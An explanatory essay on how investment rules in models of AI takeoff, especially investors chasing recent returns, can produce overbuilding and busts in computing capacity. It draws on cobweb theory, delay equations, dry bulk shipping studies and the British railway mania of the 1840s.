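# Overinvestment and bust cycles in models of AI progress with return-chasing investors

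## How models of AI progress decide what gets invested

A takeoff model is a quantitative model of how, and how fast, artificial intelligence goes from its present abilities to automating most work or most research. Such a model usually includes an investment rule, an equation that sets how much money goes into computing capacity at each date. Under some rules, investors spend more after good returns and less after bad ones. This might produce a boom and bust, in which firms build more than customers will pay for, returns drop, and spending collapses. Railways and telecom are the usual comparisons.

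Modellers define the start and end of takeoff differently. Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) measures takeoff from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to when it could readily automate 100%. Davidson admits that the 20% is fairly arbitrary. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses named milestones in its *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), including the full automation of coding and then superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

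### Why computing power matters

In AI, "compute" means the arithmetic that computer chips perform. An AI system of the current type is a very large set of adjustable numbers. Developers train it by running data through it and repeatedly adjusting those numbers, which takes compute. Running the finished system takes more compute each time someone uses it. Researchers have found that performance follows simple functions of training compute, called scaling laws, closely enough to predict a larger system's performance from that of smaller ones. The research organisation Epoch AI reviews the evidence in *GATE* (2025) and concludes that, after adjusting for better software, few factors predict performance as well as compute.

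The correction is large. In the studies that Epoch AI cites, the raw compute needed to reach a fixed level of accuracy halves every 9 to 16 months, because researchers find better algorithms. Effective compute takes this into account: it is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. Davidson splits it into three factors:

effective compute = software efficiency × operations per dollar × dollars spent

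Effective compute is the product of three factors, one of which is spending, so its growth rate is the sum of their growth rates. Of these three rates, only the growth rate of spending can fall abruptly.

Davidson's 2023 report applies this calculation to AI takeoff. Davidson's best guess was that AI able to do all cognitive tasks needs about 10,000 times the effective compute of AI able to do 20% of them, though anything from ten times to a hundred million times seemed plausible. In a simple version, where AI does nothing to speed up its own development, effective compute in the largest training run grows about fivefold a year at first, then about two and a half times a year once that run can no longer take a bigger share of the world's AI chips. At the average rate of roughly threefold a year, a factor of 10,000 takes eight years. When Davidson let AI automate part of research and production,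 and sampled over the uncertain inputs, the median fell to about three years. These estimates are old for the field, but later models still use the same arithmetic.

Better software raises the effective compute of every chip already installed, whereas a better chip design helps only those who buy the new chips. Capacity bought in a boom can therefore keep gaining effective compute after a bust stops the spending.

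*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) begins its case that compute drives AI progress with two trends. Between 2019 and 2025, compute grew at a constant exponential rate, and so did AI models' time horizon as measured by the evaluation organisation METR. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes half the time. The shared pattern is weak evidence by itself, since anything else that grew steadily over those years would fit as well. The paper therefore relies on a model in which spending on compute also feeds progress in algorithms. The model's assumptions rule out a runaway in which AI improves its own software without more chips. Anyone who thinks such a runaway is likely will think investment matters less than the trend suggests.

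### The investment loop

Investment pays for chips and the buildings to house them. With more chips, developers train better systems and run more copies. Better systems do more paid work, and the revenue, or the hope of revenue, attracts more investment. The slides of *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* also include a side loop in which better AI speeds up hardware research, which makes compute cheaper.

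Epoch AI's *GATE* used as its benchmark a leading chip priced at about $30,000, or roughly a billion billion operations a year per dollar. That price holds for small orders. Buyers of many thousands of chips also pay for cooling, power and networking, and if the whole world orders at once, the supply chain strains and each extra unit costs more. Training and running AI models then compete for the same machines, though more of one can partly substitute for the other. In *GATE*'s worked example, giving a model a hundred times more compute per task has the same effect as a tenfold larger training run.

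*Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, cites an Epoch AI estimate that the world's stock of AI compute has doubled every seven months since 2022. According to a newer figure in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, from October 2026, the compute in chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024, which is growth of about two and a half times a year. That is slower than in 2023, the year after ChatGPT's release, when Epoch AI estimates that quarterly additions grew about sixfold. But quarterly additions are still growing, and nothing in these figures resembles a bust.

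The sums are large even for the companies involved. Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026) puts capital spending by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta at over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 84% in a year, with $720–740 billion planned for the whole year. Not all of the planned spending is for AI, since a good deal of Amazon's share is outside its cloud business. Analysts at TrendForce forecast that nine American and Chinese cloud companies will together have capital spending of $957 billion in 2026 and more than $1.5 trillion in 2027, as reported in Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*.

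Engineers and customers determine most of the loop. The last link, from revenue back to investment, depends on people deciding how much to invest, so a modeller has to specify how they decide.

### Three kinds of investment rule

The simplest choice is a fixed trend, in which spending grows at a set rate g whatever AI earns. With I(t) for spending in year t,

I(t+1) = (1 + g) × I(t)

TrendForce's forecast for 2027 is equivalent to setting g = 0.6 for one year. A modeller can make g fall over time or cap spending at some share of the economy, and the rule is still the same kind as long as it doesn't depend on the returns on AI.

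Economists more often use a planner, a single imagined decision-maker who chooses all investment so as to maximise welfare. If Y(t) is what the economy produces and C(t) is what people consume, the planner picks the whole sequence I(0), I(1), I(2) and so on to maximise

C(0) + C(1)/(1+ρ) + C(2)/(1+ρ)² + … , where C(t) = Y(t) − I(t)

Here ρ is the rate at which the planner discounts the future. Every dollar of investment costs a dollar of consumption now and yields output later, so the planner adds capacity until the last dollar's worth will pay back exactly one dollar, after discounting, over its life. To do this, the planner must know what capacity will earn in future years. Models usually assume perfect foresight, meaning that whoever decides on investment knows the whole future path of the model. The basic form of *GATE* is a planner model.

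With a return-chasing rule, spending responds to recent returns. Let r(t) be what a dollar of capacity earned this year after running costs, and r* the return at which capacity just covers its full cost, including wear and a normal profit on the money tied up in it. Then

I(t+1) = I(t) × [1 + φ × (r(t) − r*)]

where φ sets how strongly investors react. The rule contains no forecast, or rather it contains a very crude one, namely that next year's returns will resemble this year's. Expecting recent returns, or their recent trend, to continue is extrapolation.

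In a hypothetical example, servers last six years and so lose about 17% of their value a year. Adding 8% for the cost of capital puts r* at about 25%. Suppose φ is 4, spending starts at 100, and capacity earns 40%. The return-chasing rule then raises spending by 60%, to 160, as would a fixed trend of 60% growth. If returns then fall to 20% because too many data centres opened together, the fixed trend raises spending to 256, while return-chasing investors cut it to 128. A planner who foresaw the crowding would not have raised spending to 160 unless later earnings would make up for the bad year.

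All three rules can produce the same investment history as long as returns stay high, so the AI industry's several years of steeply rising investment don't show which rule investors follow.

In *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, Epoch AI also expects investors to learn as they go. Because returns are uncertain, they would repeatedly invest, deploy products to gauge the returns, and then reconsider. This is close to return-chasing, though an investor who reconsiders need not extrapolate from past returns. Davidson and colleagues instead describe AI laboratories extrapolating scaling laws when they buy chips. A scaling law predicts how good the next system will be, but not what customers will pay for it once several competitors sell equivalent ones. A laboratory could therefore be right about the technology and still lose money on the chips.

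*Toward a new AI winter?* (Roman and Bertolotti, 2026) uses a cruder rule, in which investment z rises with the product of supply x and demand y and decays in proportion to its own size, dz/dt = αxy − cz. The product stands in for sales, so investment follows revenue, whether or not the revenue covers costs. *The AI Investment Cycle* (2026) describes another reason to invest. Firms spend because their rivals do, since falling behind could destroy a company while overinvesting only loses it money. Such firms could overbuild even if their expectations about returns were perfectly accurate.

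### Overshoot, glut and bust

For any state of demand, some amount of capacity earns just enough to cover its full cost. An overshoot is a rise in capacity above that level. A glut is the period in which capacity stays above it and earns less than it cost. A bust is a sharp fall in investment after an overshoot.

The amount of capacity that firms can run profitably changes with demand. If demand for AI grows, a data centre that was surplus in one year can become profitable two years later, even if firms scrap no chips. A glut can also end because old machines wear out faster than firms replace them.

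A bust usually need not reduce computing power, because investment is a flow and capacity is a stock. Suppose an industry has 200 units of capacity, has been adding 100 a year, and loses a sixth of its stock to wear each year. If spending halves, which would be a severe bust, the industry still adds 50 units and loses about 33. Capacity grows to about 217, compared with about 267 if spending had held steady. If software kept improving even at the slow end of the range Epoch AI cites, effective compute would rise by about 80% that year. It is less clear whether software would keep improving at that pace, since researchers need compute for their experiments.

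### Four things people call a bubble

These definitions leave out the term "bubble", which Wang and Chen (2026) call "conceptually unstable" in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*. Writers do use it differently. Hoque counts three AI bubbles in *There isn’t an AI bubble—there are three*, and the economist Brad DeLong counts eight in *Yes: AI Is a Bubble* (2025). To study takeoff models, it is enough to distinguish four things: overpriced shares, overbuilt capacity, falling investment, and failure of the technology.

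The term "bubble" has a fairly strict meaning in finance. Wang and Chen write the price of an asset as P = F + B, where F is the value that expected future cash flows justify and B is the bubble. A software start-up that owns no data centres can have a large bubble in its share price, and that bubble can burst without leaving a glut of chips. Firms can also overbuild while their shares are fairly priced, if shareholders already expect the new capacity to earn poorly.

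A fall in share prices does not necessarily reduce investment either. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost almost 13% of its market value in one day in October 2026, after results that *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) describes as a miss on both earnings and revenue. The company left its spending plan for the year unchanged and, as Fitzgerald records, expected a significant increase in 2027. Share prices still matter to a takeoff model, but only indirectly, through their effect on how cheaply firms can raise money.

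Investment can also fall without excess capacity. Microsoft trimmed its planned 2026 spending by $5 billion that same week because outside suppliers were late delivering capacity, while its finance chief said that demand still exceeded supply. Fund managers seem to treat overbuilding and cutbacks as separate questions. *Investor skepticism won't end the AI era. It will fix it* (Stringham, 2026) cites a November 2026 Bank of America survey in which a record net 38% said that companies were overinvesting in AI, and 52% expected at least one of the largest infrastructure providers to announce a cut within six months.

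The dot-com crash is the standard example of a bust that didn't mean the technology had failed. Wang and Chen note that many internet companies of the late 1990s were wildly overvalued, but the internet still became central to the economy. Conversely, AI progress could stall next year while every existing data centre stays full, serving today's models to paying customers.

A return-chasing rule directly affects capacity and investment. In a model of AI, it may produce cycles, or demand may grow fast enough to use whatever firms build. Whether any cycles would change when advanced AI arrives is a separate question. An overshoot puts chips in place earlier than a planner would have bought them, so AI developers may be ahead of schedule when the bust comes and behind it some years later.

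## How chasing recent returns leads to overbuilding

Economists have studied this kind of investment error since the 1930s, at first mostly in farming. A farmer who breeds more pigs because pork is expensive today will sell them months later, alongside every other farmer who did the same, so the price will fall. The standard account of the theory is Ezekiel's *The Cobweb Theorem* (1938). The theory is named after its usual diagram, in which price and quantity circle the point where supply meets demand in a path that looks like a cobweb.

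### The cobweb model

In the basic model, producers choose their output one period before they sell it, and they expect the current price to last. Let p(t) be the gap between the price and its equilibrium level. For each unit by which the price rises, producers supply s more units in the next period and buyers want d fewer units at once. Buyers take whatever producers bring to market, so −d × p(t) = s × p(t−1), which gives

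p(t) = −(s/d) × p(t−1)

If s/d is 0.8, a price 10 above equilibrium is followed by one 8 below it, then one 6.4 above, and the market settles. If s/d is 1.25, the same initial gap of 10 grows to 12.5, then 15.6, and keeps growing.

The cobweb model needs fairly special conditions. Ezekiel required that producers expect present prices to continue, ignore their own effect on the market, and need at least a full period to change output, and that the available supply set the price (Poitras, 2023, *Cobweb Theory, Market Stability, and Price Expectations*). In 1939, the economist Norman Buchanan argued that the model's growing cycles could not last, because producers' losses would exceed their profits.

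Nerlove (1958), in *Adaptive Expectations and Cobweb Phenomena*, gave producers a longer memory. With adaptive expectations, a producer corrects the last forecast e by a fraction β of its error:

e(t) = e(t−1) + β × [p(t−1) − e(t−1)]

With β = 1, the farmer expects today's price to continue. With a smaller β, one high price moves the forecast less. The price gap is multiplied by 1 − β(1 + s/d) each period, so the market settles whenever s/d is below 2/β − 1. That limit is 1 for β = 1 and 3 for β = 0.5. A longer memory therefore makes a cobweb market more stable, but does not guarantee that it settles. Nerlove estimated the model on American crops from 1909 to 1932 and found that cotton and corn were stable but wheat was not.

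### Muth's objection

In the plain cobweb model, producers are wrong every time because they expect a high price to be followed by another high one, when it is always followed by a low one. Muth (1961) pointed out in *Rational Expectations and the Theory of Price Movements* that anyone who understood such a market could profit by storing the product, running a firm or selling forecasts to the other firms. If enough people did this, the cycle would disappear.

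Muth instead proposed the hypothesis of rational expectations, which holds that firms' expectations match, on average, the predictions of the correct theory of their market. Firms can disagree and be wrong, but their average error can't follow a pattern that past information would have revealed. If the only shocks are random and last one period, such firms expect the equilibrium price, and the cobweb cycle disappears.

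Rational firms may still use past prices to forecast. Muth showed that when a shock to supply is permanent, the best forecast is a weighted average of past prices, as under adaptive expectations. But the right weights depend on how strongly supply and demand respond to price. If supply responds twice as strongly as demand (s/d = 2), the latest price should get a weight of one third, and the market reaches its new equilibrium one period after the shock. If farmers in the same market instead expected the latest price to last, they would produce growing cycles. Forecasting from past returns can therefore be rational, but it becomes a mistake when investors forget that other investors are reacting to the same returns.

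Muth's evidence counts against the plain cobweb model. Firms' average forecasts were more accurate than simple extrapolation. They also tended to move in the same direction as the outcome, whereas producers in a cobweb model expect the opposite of what happens. Real hog cycles were also longer than the two production periods between price peaks in the model. Random shocks alone can generate fairly regular cycles, so a regular cycle doesn't show that producers are making systematic errors.

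The profit motive may not always produce good forecasts. DeCanio (1979), in *Rational Expectations and Learning from Experience*, argued that whether competition drives out poor forecasters depends on the cost and technical difficulty of rational forecasting. Branch (2002), in *Local convergence properties of a cobweb model with rationally heterogeneous expectations*, analysed a cobweb market in which producers choose among rational, adaptive and naive forecasts. Prices in this market can settle if the adaptive forecast is free and gives enough weight to the past. Where good forecasts cost money, producers have little reason to pay for them while prices are calm, because a crude forecast is then nearly as accurate. Once enough producers stop paying, prices can become unstable again.

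### When capacity lasts for years

The cobweb model leaves out the durability of assets, which matters a great deal for AI chips. A farmer sells a pig once, but a ship or a data centre stays in the market for years, so overbuilding in one period leaves excess capacity in the next.

Tinbergen had already written an equation for lasting capacity in *Ein Schiffbauzyklus?* ("A shipbuilding cycle?", 1931). Keller's *Generalized Differential-Difference Equations to Economic Dynamics and Control* (2010) explains that shipbuilding in this equation depends on how far total tonnage one to two years earlier was from its average, which gives a cycle of about eight years. The model below uses the same idea in discrete periods, with made-up numbers, and is only an illustration.

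Let x(t) be the natural logarithm of capacity divided by its break-even level, the amount of capacity that just covers its full cost. At x = 0 capacity breaks even. At x = −0.4 it is 67% of the break-even level, and at x = 0.4 it is 149%. Returns are high when capacity is short, so write

r(t) − r* = −h × x(t)

where r* is again the return that just covers full cost. Investors see this return and make capacity grow by b for each unit of excess return. Capacity ordered on the returns of period t−L comes into use in period t+1, where L is the build delay. (With L = 0, meaning no delay, investors see this period's returns and the new capacity is at work in the next.) If demand stands still, then

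x(t+1) = x(t) − a × x(t−L), where a = b × h

The number a measures how strongly building responds to a shortage or surplus. Suppose capacity earns 40% when x is −0.4 and needs 25% to break even. Then h is 0.15 / 0.4 = 0.375. If investors add 1.6% to capacity for each percentage point of excess return, a is 1.6 × 0.375 = 0.6.

There is an old case for assuming that investors behave like this. Tinbergen (1935), in *Annual Survey*, held that businesses give current profits heavy weight when forming profit expectations, and that investment follows expected profits. But he also admitted that hardly anyone had tested statistically what determines new investment. The equation implies a milder response than the return-chasing rule given earlier, under which spending keeps rising while returns are above r*, and so peaks just when the shortage has ended.

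For L = 1, the behaviour follows from a quadratic equation. Trying a solution of the form x(t) = λ^t gives λ² − λ + a = 0, so

λ = [1 ± √(1 − 4a)] / 2

Up to a = 1/4, both values of λ are real numbers between 0 and 1, and a long-standing shortage shrinks smoothly to nothing. Above 1/4, the number under the square root is negative, so x moves in waves and capacity overshoots. Each λ then has size √a, so the waves die out if a is below 1 and grow if a is above 1.

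Mathematicians have worked out both limits for any delay L. Berezansky and Braverman (2009), in *New Stability Conditions for Linear Difference Equations using Bohl-Perron Type Theorems*, give the condition for avoiding waves as a ≤ L^L/(L+1)^(L+1). The waves die out when a is below 2cos(πL/(2L+1)), a result Matsunaga (1999), in *The asymptotic stability of xₙ₊₁ − xₙ + Axₙ₋ₖ = 0*, credits to earlier authors.

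| Build delay L | Smooth adjustment up to a = | Waves die out below a = | Length of wave at that limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 periods |
| 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 6 periods |
| 2 | 0.148 | 0.618 | 10 periods |
| 3 | 0.105 | 0.445 | 14 periods |

A longer build delay lowers both limits, because investors place more orders before they see the effect of the first ones. An industry with a = 0.7 settles down if L is 1 but has growing cycles if L is 2. The delay could lengthen in the middle of a boom and set off growing cycles, even if investors became no more eager. Tinbergen argued that production lags lengthen during an upswing, once businesses have used up their surplus stocks of materials.

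The growing cycles shouldn't be taken literally, because in the equation investors can remove capacity as easily as they add it, whereas real capacity usually shrinks only as fast as it wears out. Buchanan's objection applies here too, since investors who lose more in each cycle will eventually run out of money.

### A worked example

Take a = 0.6 and L = 1, and suppose that x has been −0.4 for two periods, so that the industry has a third less capacity than customers would pay for. In the following periods x is

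−0.16, 0.08, 0.176, 0.128, 0.022, −0.054

The shortage is gone by the second of these periods, but capacity keeps growing for one more period and ends up 19% above the break-even level. With the returns assumed above, capacity then earns about 18%, below the 25% needed to break even. Investors then cut back too far, and a few periods later a small shortage appears. A full cycle takes about seven periods.

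The overshoot occurs because capacity that investors order during a shortage arrives after the shortage ends. The oil tanker market is an extreme case. Randers (1981) notes in *Waves and Oil Tankers* that in late 1973 there was nearly as much tonnage on order as afloat, and that cancelling orders was expensive for owners.

Avoiding this mistake doesn't take much foresight. Investors who add up all the capacity already on order know what x will be when the next orders start to arrive. If they respond to that figure as strongly as before, x goes −0.16, −0.064, −0.026, with no overshoot. This supports Muth's side of the argument, because an order book is much easier to get than a theory of the market. But each firm knows only its own orders for certain, and its rivals may have good reasons to hide or exaggerate theirs.

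The error is also harder to notice here than in the plain cobweb model. Over the six deliveries in the example, investors who expect today's above-normal or below-normal returns to last until delivery are right three times and wrong three times. Each wave lasts seven periods, which might be seven years, so an investor won't see many waves in a career.

When capacity is durable, averaging over past returns makes the overshoot worse, although it dampens the swings in a cobweb market. If investors move their forecast only halfway towards each new return (β = 0.5), they keep acting on the old shortage after it has ended, so averaging acts like a longer build delay. In the example, capacity then rises to 36% above the break-even level instead of 19%.

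Other investors extrapolate the trend in returns. Poitras traces this version to papers by Richard Goodwin in 1947 and Arnold Collery in 1955, which added a fraction θ of the latest price change to the latest price. In the present model without a build delay, it becomes

x(t+1) = x(t) − a × [x(t) + θ × (x(t) − x(t−1))]

Without trend-following, the market settles if a is below 2. With trend-following (θ > 0), this requires a(1 + 2θ) to be below 2, which lowers the limit on a to 1 when θ = 0.5 and to two thirds when θ = 1.

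Following the trend doesn't always make overbuilding worse. In the worked example with its build delay, θ = 0.5 reduces the overshoot from 19% to 11%, because returns start falling before the shortage is gone and trend-followers respond by ordering less. If returns had been rising, they would have ordered more. Trend-following still makes the market as a whole more fragile, since with L = 1 it lowers the largest stable value of a from 1 to about 0.83.

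### Slow markets and fast markets

So far demand has stood still. Now let the break-even level grow by g each period, measured in logarithms, and suppose that investors know this and build for it. Capacity then grows by

g − a × x(t−L)

The growth in demand and the growth that investors planned for cancel out, so x follows exactly the same path as before. Only the growth rate of capacity changes.

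| Period | x | Growth of capacity if g = 0.05 | Growth of capacity if g = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.16 | 0.29 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 0.08 | 0.29 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 0.176 | 0.146 | 0.596 |
| 5 | 0.128 | 0.002 | 0.452 |
| 6 | 0.022 | −0.056 | 0.394 |

Investors make the same error in both markets and their returns fall by the same amount, but only the slow market contracts. Its capacity stops growing and then shrinks by about 5%. Capacity in the fast market more than doubles each period during the boom and still grows by 48% at the worst point.

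The difference is even clearer in spending. Suppose that a sixth of capacity wears out each period and the price of new capacity stays the same. In the slow market, investment falls by 65% between period 3 and period 6, which is a bust. The fast market also has a glut, but it has no bust because investment rises in every period.

This protection depends on investors being right about g. Suppose the fast market is in balance when demand growth drops unexpectedly from 0.5 to 0.3. With L = 1, investors have committed to two periods of growth at the old rate before they can react, so capacity ends up 49% above the break-even level. This overshoot is much larger than the one in the worked example, even though the investors weren't chasing returns. They only assumed that demand would keep growing as it had.

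### When more computing creates its own demand

More AI chips lead to better models, and so to more demand, whereas extra capacity in most industries does little to increase demand (a new tanker doesn't create more oil to ship). If m is the strength of the feedback from AI capacity to demand, each 1% of extra capacity raises the break-even level by m%.

A 1% increase in capacity then closes only (1 − m)% of the gap between capacity and demand. The equation becomes

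x(t+1) = x(t) − (1 − m) × a × x(t−L)

and the effective response is (1 − m)a. In the worked example a is 0.6, so m = 0.6 lowers the effective response to 0.24. This is just under the limit of 1/4, and the overshoot disappears. From −0.4 the shortage shrinks to −0.30, −0.21, −0.14 and so on, and it never turns into a surplus.

Feedback also makes the industry much larger in the end. Without it, capacity has to grow by 49% to end the shortage. With m = 0.6, demand keeps rising as investors build, and capacity has to grow by 172%. Any steady growth in demand from other sources is multiplied in the same way, by 1/(1 − m), so 0.05 a period becomes 0.125. Feedback can therefore turn a slow-growing market into a moderately fast-growing one, in which an overshoot does less damage to investment.

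At m = 1, each addition to capacity raises demand as much as supply, so the shortage never closes. Above 1, building makes the shortage worse. In either case, building can't create a glut, and the mechanism described in this section fails. Something else could still cause a surplus, such as a new law that kept customers from using AI. If m were above 1 and feedback worked equally well in reverse, cutting capacity would then deepen the surplus, because demand would fall by more than supply. But feedback would probably be weaker in reverse, since developers would still know how to build good models after switching off some chips.

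All of this assumes that the new demand appears as soon as the new capacity does. In practice, developers first have to train a model on the chips, and customers then have to change how they work. In the example with m = 0.6, capacity still doesn't overshoot if demand lags by one period. With a lag of two periods, capacity rises to 8% above the break-even level. With a lag of three, it overshoots by the full 19%, the same as with no feedback, because the extra demand hasn't arrived when capacity peaks.

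The three-period case then gets worse for investors. They respond to the glut by cutting capacity by 14%, and the demand created by the earlier building reaches the market only after that cut. Capacity is soon 27% too low. During the glut, an observer might conclude that the technology had disappointed, even though demand was only delayed.

### When returns are accelerating

Extrapolators expect too little when returns are rising at an accelerating rate. Suppose that capacity earns 10%, 12%, 16% and then 24%, with the increase doubling each time. Investors who expect the latest return to continue will forecast 24% for the next period, and those who expect the latest increase to repeat will forecast 32%. If the increase doubles again, the actual return will be 40%.

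The same happens with demand when investors in the original worked example, without feedback, build for the latest growth rate they have seen. If demand growth rises by 0.1 each period, the rate they used for each order is always 0.2 too low by the time the capacity arrives. Investors respond to the resulting high returns, but only enough to keep the shortage from getting worse. Capacity settles at 28% below the break-even level and stays there for as long as growth accelerates.

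Even a constant growth rate causes a shortage if investors respond only to returns and never build ahead of demand. x then settles at −g/a. With a = 0.6, capacity ends up 8% too low in the slow market and more than 50% too low in the fast market, where g is 0.5.

Many takeoff models describe such a period, in which AI speeds up the research that improves AI and each year brings more progress than the last. Return-chasing investors would be short of chips throughout the period and build too many afterward. If demand growth in the example stops accelerating and holds steady, the orders that investors placed during the shortage keep arriving, and capacity is about 14% too high within four periods.

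## What shipping, railways and telecom show

Return-chasing produces gluts in the equations above, but that doesn't show that real investors chase returns. The most careful measurements come from dry bulk shipping, which carries coal, ore and grain. *Waves in Ship Prices and Investment* (Greenwood and Hanson, 2015) covers the industry from 1976 to 2011.

### Dry bulk ships

Bulk carriers suit such a study because they are much alike and owners regularly sell used ones. An economist can therefore calculate what an investor would have earned by buying a ship, hiring it out for a year and selling it again. A new ship usually arrives about two years after it is ordered and lasts about 25 years.

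Greenwood and Hanson found that when ships earned a lot, used ships were expensive and owners ordered many new ones. Investors who bought ships at those times got low returns. They probably expected the high earnings to last longer than they did, since buyers who foresaw the fall would have paid less. The other possibility is that they were content with low returns during booms, which seems unlikely in such a risky business.

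The shipowners in Greenwood and Hanson's model extrapolate demand, expecting a surge to fade more slowly than it does. They also underestimate how many ships their competitors will order in response, which Greenwood and Hanson call competition neglect. L'Huillier, Lopez and Singh (2025), in *A Behavioral Foundation for the Investment Wedge*, illustrate competition neglect with a film executive's explanation of why studios release so many expensive films on the same weekend. Each studio thinks about its own story and marketing departments and forgets that the others are doing the same.

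The algebra is in Greenwood and Hanson's *Internet Appendix* (2013). Let c be the share of competitors' response that owners anticipate, so that c = 1 means no neglect and c = 0 means that owners expect competitors to order nothing extra. Let a be the fraction of the gap between the present fleet and its long-run level that owners close each year, and R the yearly return they require. The last ingredient is a ratio, u. Its numerator is the amount by which one more ship lowers the yearly earnings of every ship, and its denominator is the amount by which ordering one more ship in a year raises the cost of adding ships. After some rearranging, the model gives

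c × a² + (R + c × u) × a = u

In a made-up example, R is 10%, u is 0.1, and a ship costs 100 to replace and normally earns 10 a year. Demand then rises permanently, and earnings jump to 20 a year.

| Share of competitors' response that owners anticipate | Gap closed in a year (a) | Price of a ship after the jump | Buyer's return over the next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 23% | 123 | 10% |
| Half | 32% | 132 | 5% |
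| None | 100% | 200 | −45% |

All these owners are right that demand has risen permanently, so their poor returns come only from neglecting how competitors will respond. Owners who expect no response value a ship as if it would earn 20 a year forever. They order so many ships that earnings per ship fall back to 10 within a year, and a ship that cost them 200 is then worth 100.

The number a means the same as in the previous section's delay equation, where capacity with no build delay overshoots if a is above 1. In Greenwood and Hanson's model, a exceeds 1 only if u × (1 − c) is greater than c + R. This can't happen when c = 1, so owners who fully anticipate their competitors' response never overshoot after a lasting rise in demand. If they anticipate half of it, u has to be above 1.2, which is twelve times its value in the example. Growing cycles also require c to be below one half. Competition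 neglect therefore leads to disappointing returns much more readily than to a glut.

A glut comes about more easily when demand fades. If R and u stay the same and 60% of a surge in demand survives each year, but owners believe 80% does, this error alone makes them order 76% more ships at the start of the surge than they should. Anticipating only half of the competitors' response would, by itself, raise orders by 17%. With both errors, orders are 117% too high, more than the sum of the two, because each amplifies the other. The fleet then grows about twice as much before it peaks as it would without the errors, and the later slump in earnings is about twice as deep. Owners who made no errors would also go through a small slump, because ships outlast the surge that justified them, so a glut isn't proof that anybody made a mistake.

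Greenwood and Hanson estimated the model by finding the parameters that made simulated shipping histories best match the real one in averages, variances and regression coefficients. They concluded that modest errors in expectations can produce dramatic excess swings in prices and investment.

The appendix also says that one can tell which error owners are making by regressing a ship's later return on current earnings and current investment together, and checking the signs of the two coefficients.

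| Owners' error | Coefficient on earnings | Coefficient on investment |
|---|---|---|
| None | zero | zero |
| Competition neglect only | zero | negative |
| Extrapolating demand only | negative | positive |
| Both | negative | negative if neglect is the more important, otherwise positive |

The positive sign makes sense because, for a given level of earnings, heavy ordering indicates that ships are scarce. Light ordering indicates that demand is unusually high and will probably fade, which extrapolators don't expect.

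*An analysis of irrational behaviour in container shipping*, a master's thesis, applied similar tests to container ships. It found that investors valued ships as if earnings returned to normal much more slowly than they do, which is evidence that they extrapolate. The thesis rejected competition neglect because the link between investment and later returns was statistically insignificant. This seems too quick. In a regression of returns on investment alone, either extrapolation or competition neglect makes the coefficient negative, so a weak result counts against both. In a regression that also includes earnings, the two errors push the investment coefficient in opposite directions, so an estimate near zero could mean that investors make both.

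In the appendix, competition neglect has larger effects on returns when extra capacity pushes earnings down sharply, and extrapolating demand has larger effects when it doesn't. This may be the more useful result for AI. If more computing creates much of its own demand, each extra data centre lowers earnings by less, so AI investors would have more to fear from misjudging demand than from neglecting competition.

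L'Huillier and colleagues put competition neglect into a model of a whole economy. After productivity rises, firms invest more than they would if they understood their competitors, and later they invest less. The model produces this boom and bust without extrapolation, but only with a great deal of neglect. Firms give 10% weight to their competitors' true response and 90% to the assumption that investment stays normal. The economists chose the 10% so that the model would match how strongly high share prices predict low later returns, so the match isn't independent evidence that firms are this inattentive.

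### What finance chiefs expect

Greenwood and Hanson inferred shipowners' beliefs from prices and orders because they had no record of what owners expected. *Expectations and Investment* (Gennaioli, Ma and Shleifer, 2016) instead used chief financial officers' answers to a quarterly survey by Duke University. Expected earnings growth explained both companies' planned investment and their actual investment. It also contained information missing from economists' usual predictors, such as Tobin's q, the market value of installed capital divided by its replacement cost. These results are good evidence for the link Tinbergen had assumed between expected profits and investment.

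Gennaioli and colleagues could also predict the errors in the officers' forecasts from past earnings. The pattern suggested that the officers were extrapolating, which counts against Muth's hypothesis.

The survey covers companies in ordinary lines of business, so it's less clear how well the result applies to a new technology. The officers who answered also risked nothing by being wrong, but their answers predicted real spending, which suggests that they weren't careless. The study supports an investment rule in which spending follows expected earnings, and those expectations give too much weight to recent earnings. It doesn't show how strongly spending would react to recent earnings in an industry that doubles its capacity every year.

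### The British railway boom of the 1840s

Railways were still a new technology in the 1840s, so they are a closer comparison for AI than bulk carriers are. British railway shares doubled in price between 1843 and 1845, and railway investment peaked at about 7% of national income, according to Advance's *The AI bubble with four clocks out of sync*. Costs then overran, revenues fell short and credit tightened. By the end of the decade the share index was about 65% below its peak.

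The next wave of investors had reason to be optimistic, because they had just seen sceptics proved wrong. Britain's railway boom of the 1830s had looked like a mistake in the slump that followed, but traffic then grew, and by 1844 the leading lines were paying good dividends. Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician who studies investment manias, describes that boom as a success in *This Time Is Different* (2010). In *Collective Hallucinations and Inefficient Markets* (2010), he argues that the later investors could still have worked out from figures available to them that traffic would not support so many lines.

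Campbell and Turner's *Dispelling the Myth of the Naive Investor during the British Railway Mania* (2012) finds that experienced investors also bought heavily, which is evidence against the popular explanation that the buyers were amateurs. Campbell's *Myopic Rationality in a Mania* (2012) finds that investors predicted dividends fairly well for the next few years but did not foresee the decline after the new lines opened. Those lines were already public knowledge, so the mistake resembles competition neglect more than simple overconfidence about the technology.

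The build delay was long because a company needed an Act of Parliament before it could start, and construction then took several years. Shareholders paid for their shares in instalments as the work went on, so money they promised in 1845 was spent from 1846 to 1848. Spending peaked in 1847, about two years after share prices, and had fallen by more than two thirds by the early 1850s. The fall would have come later if companies had not abandoned about a third of the mileage that Parliament authorised.

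The railway network kept growing during the bust. According to Mitchell's *British Historical Statistics* (1988), the length of line open in Great Britain rose by more than half between the end of 1847 and the end of 1850, while spending was collapsing. This is an example of the difference between investment and capacity described earlier.

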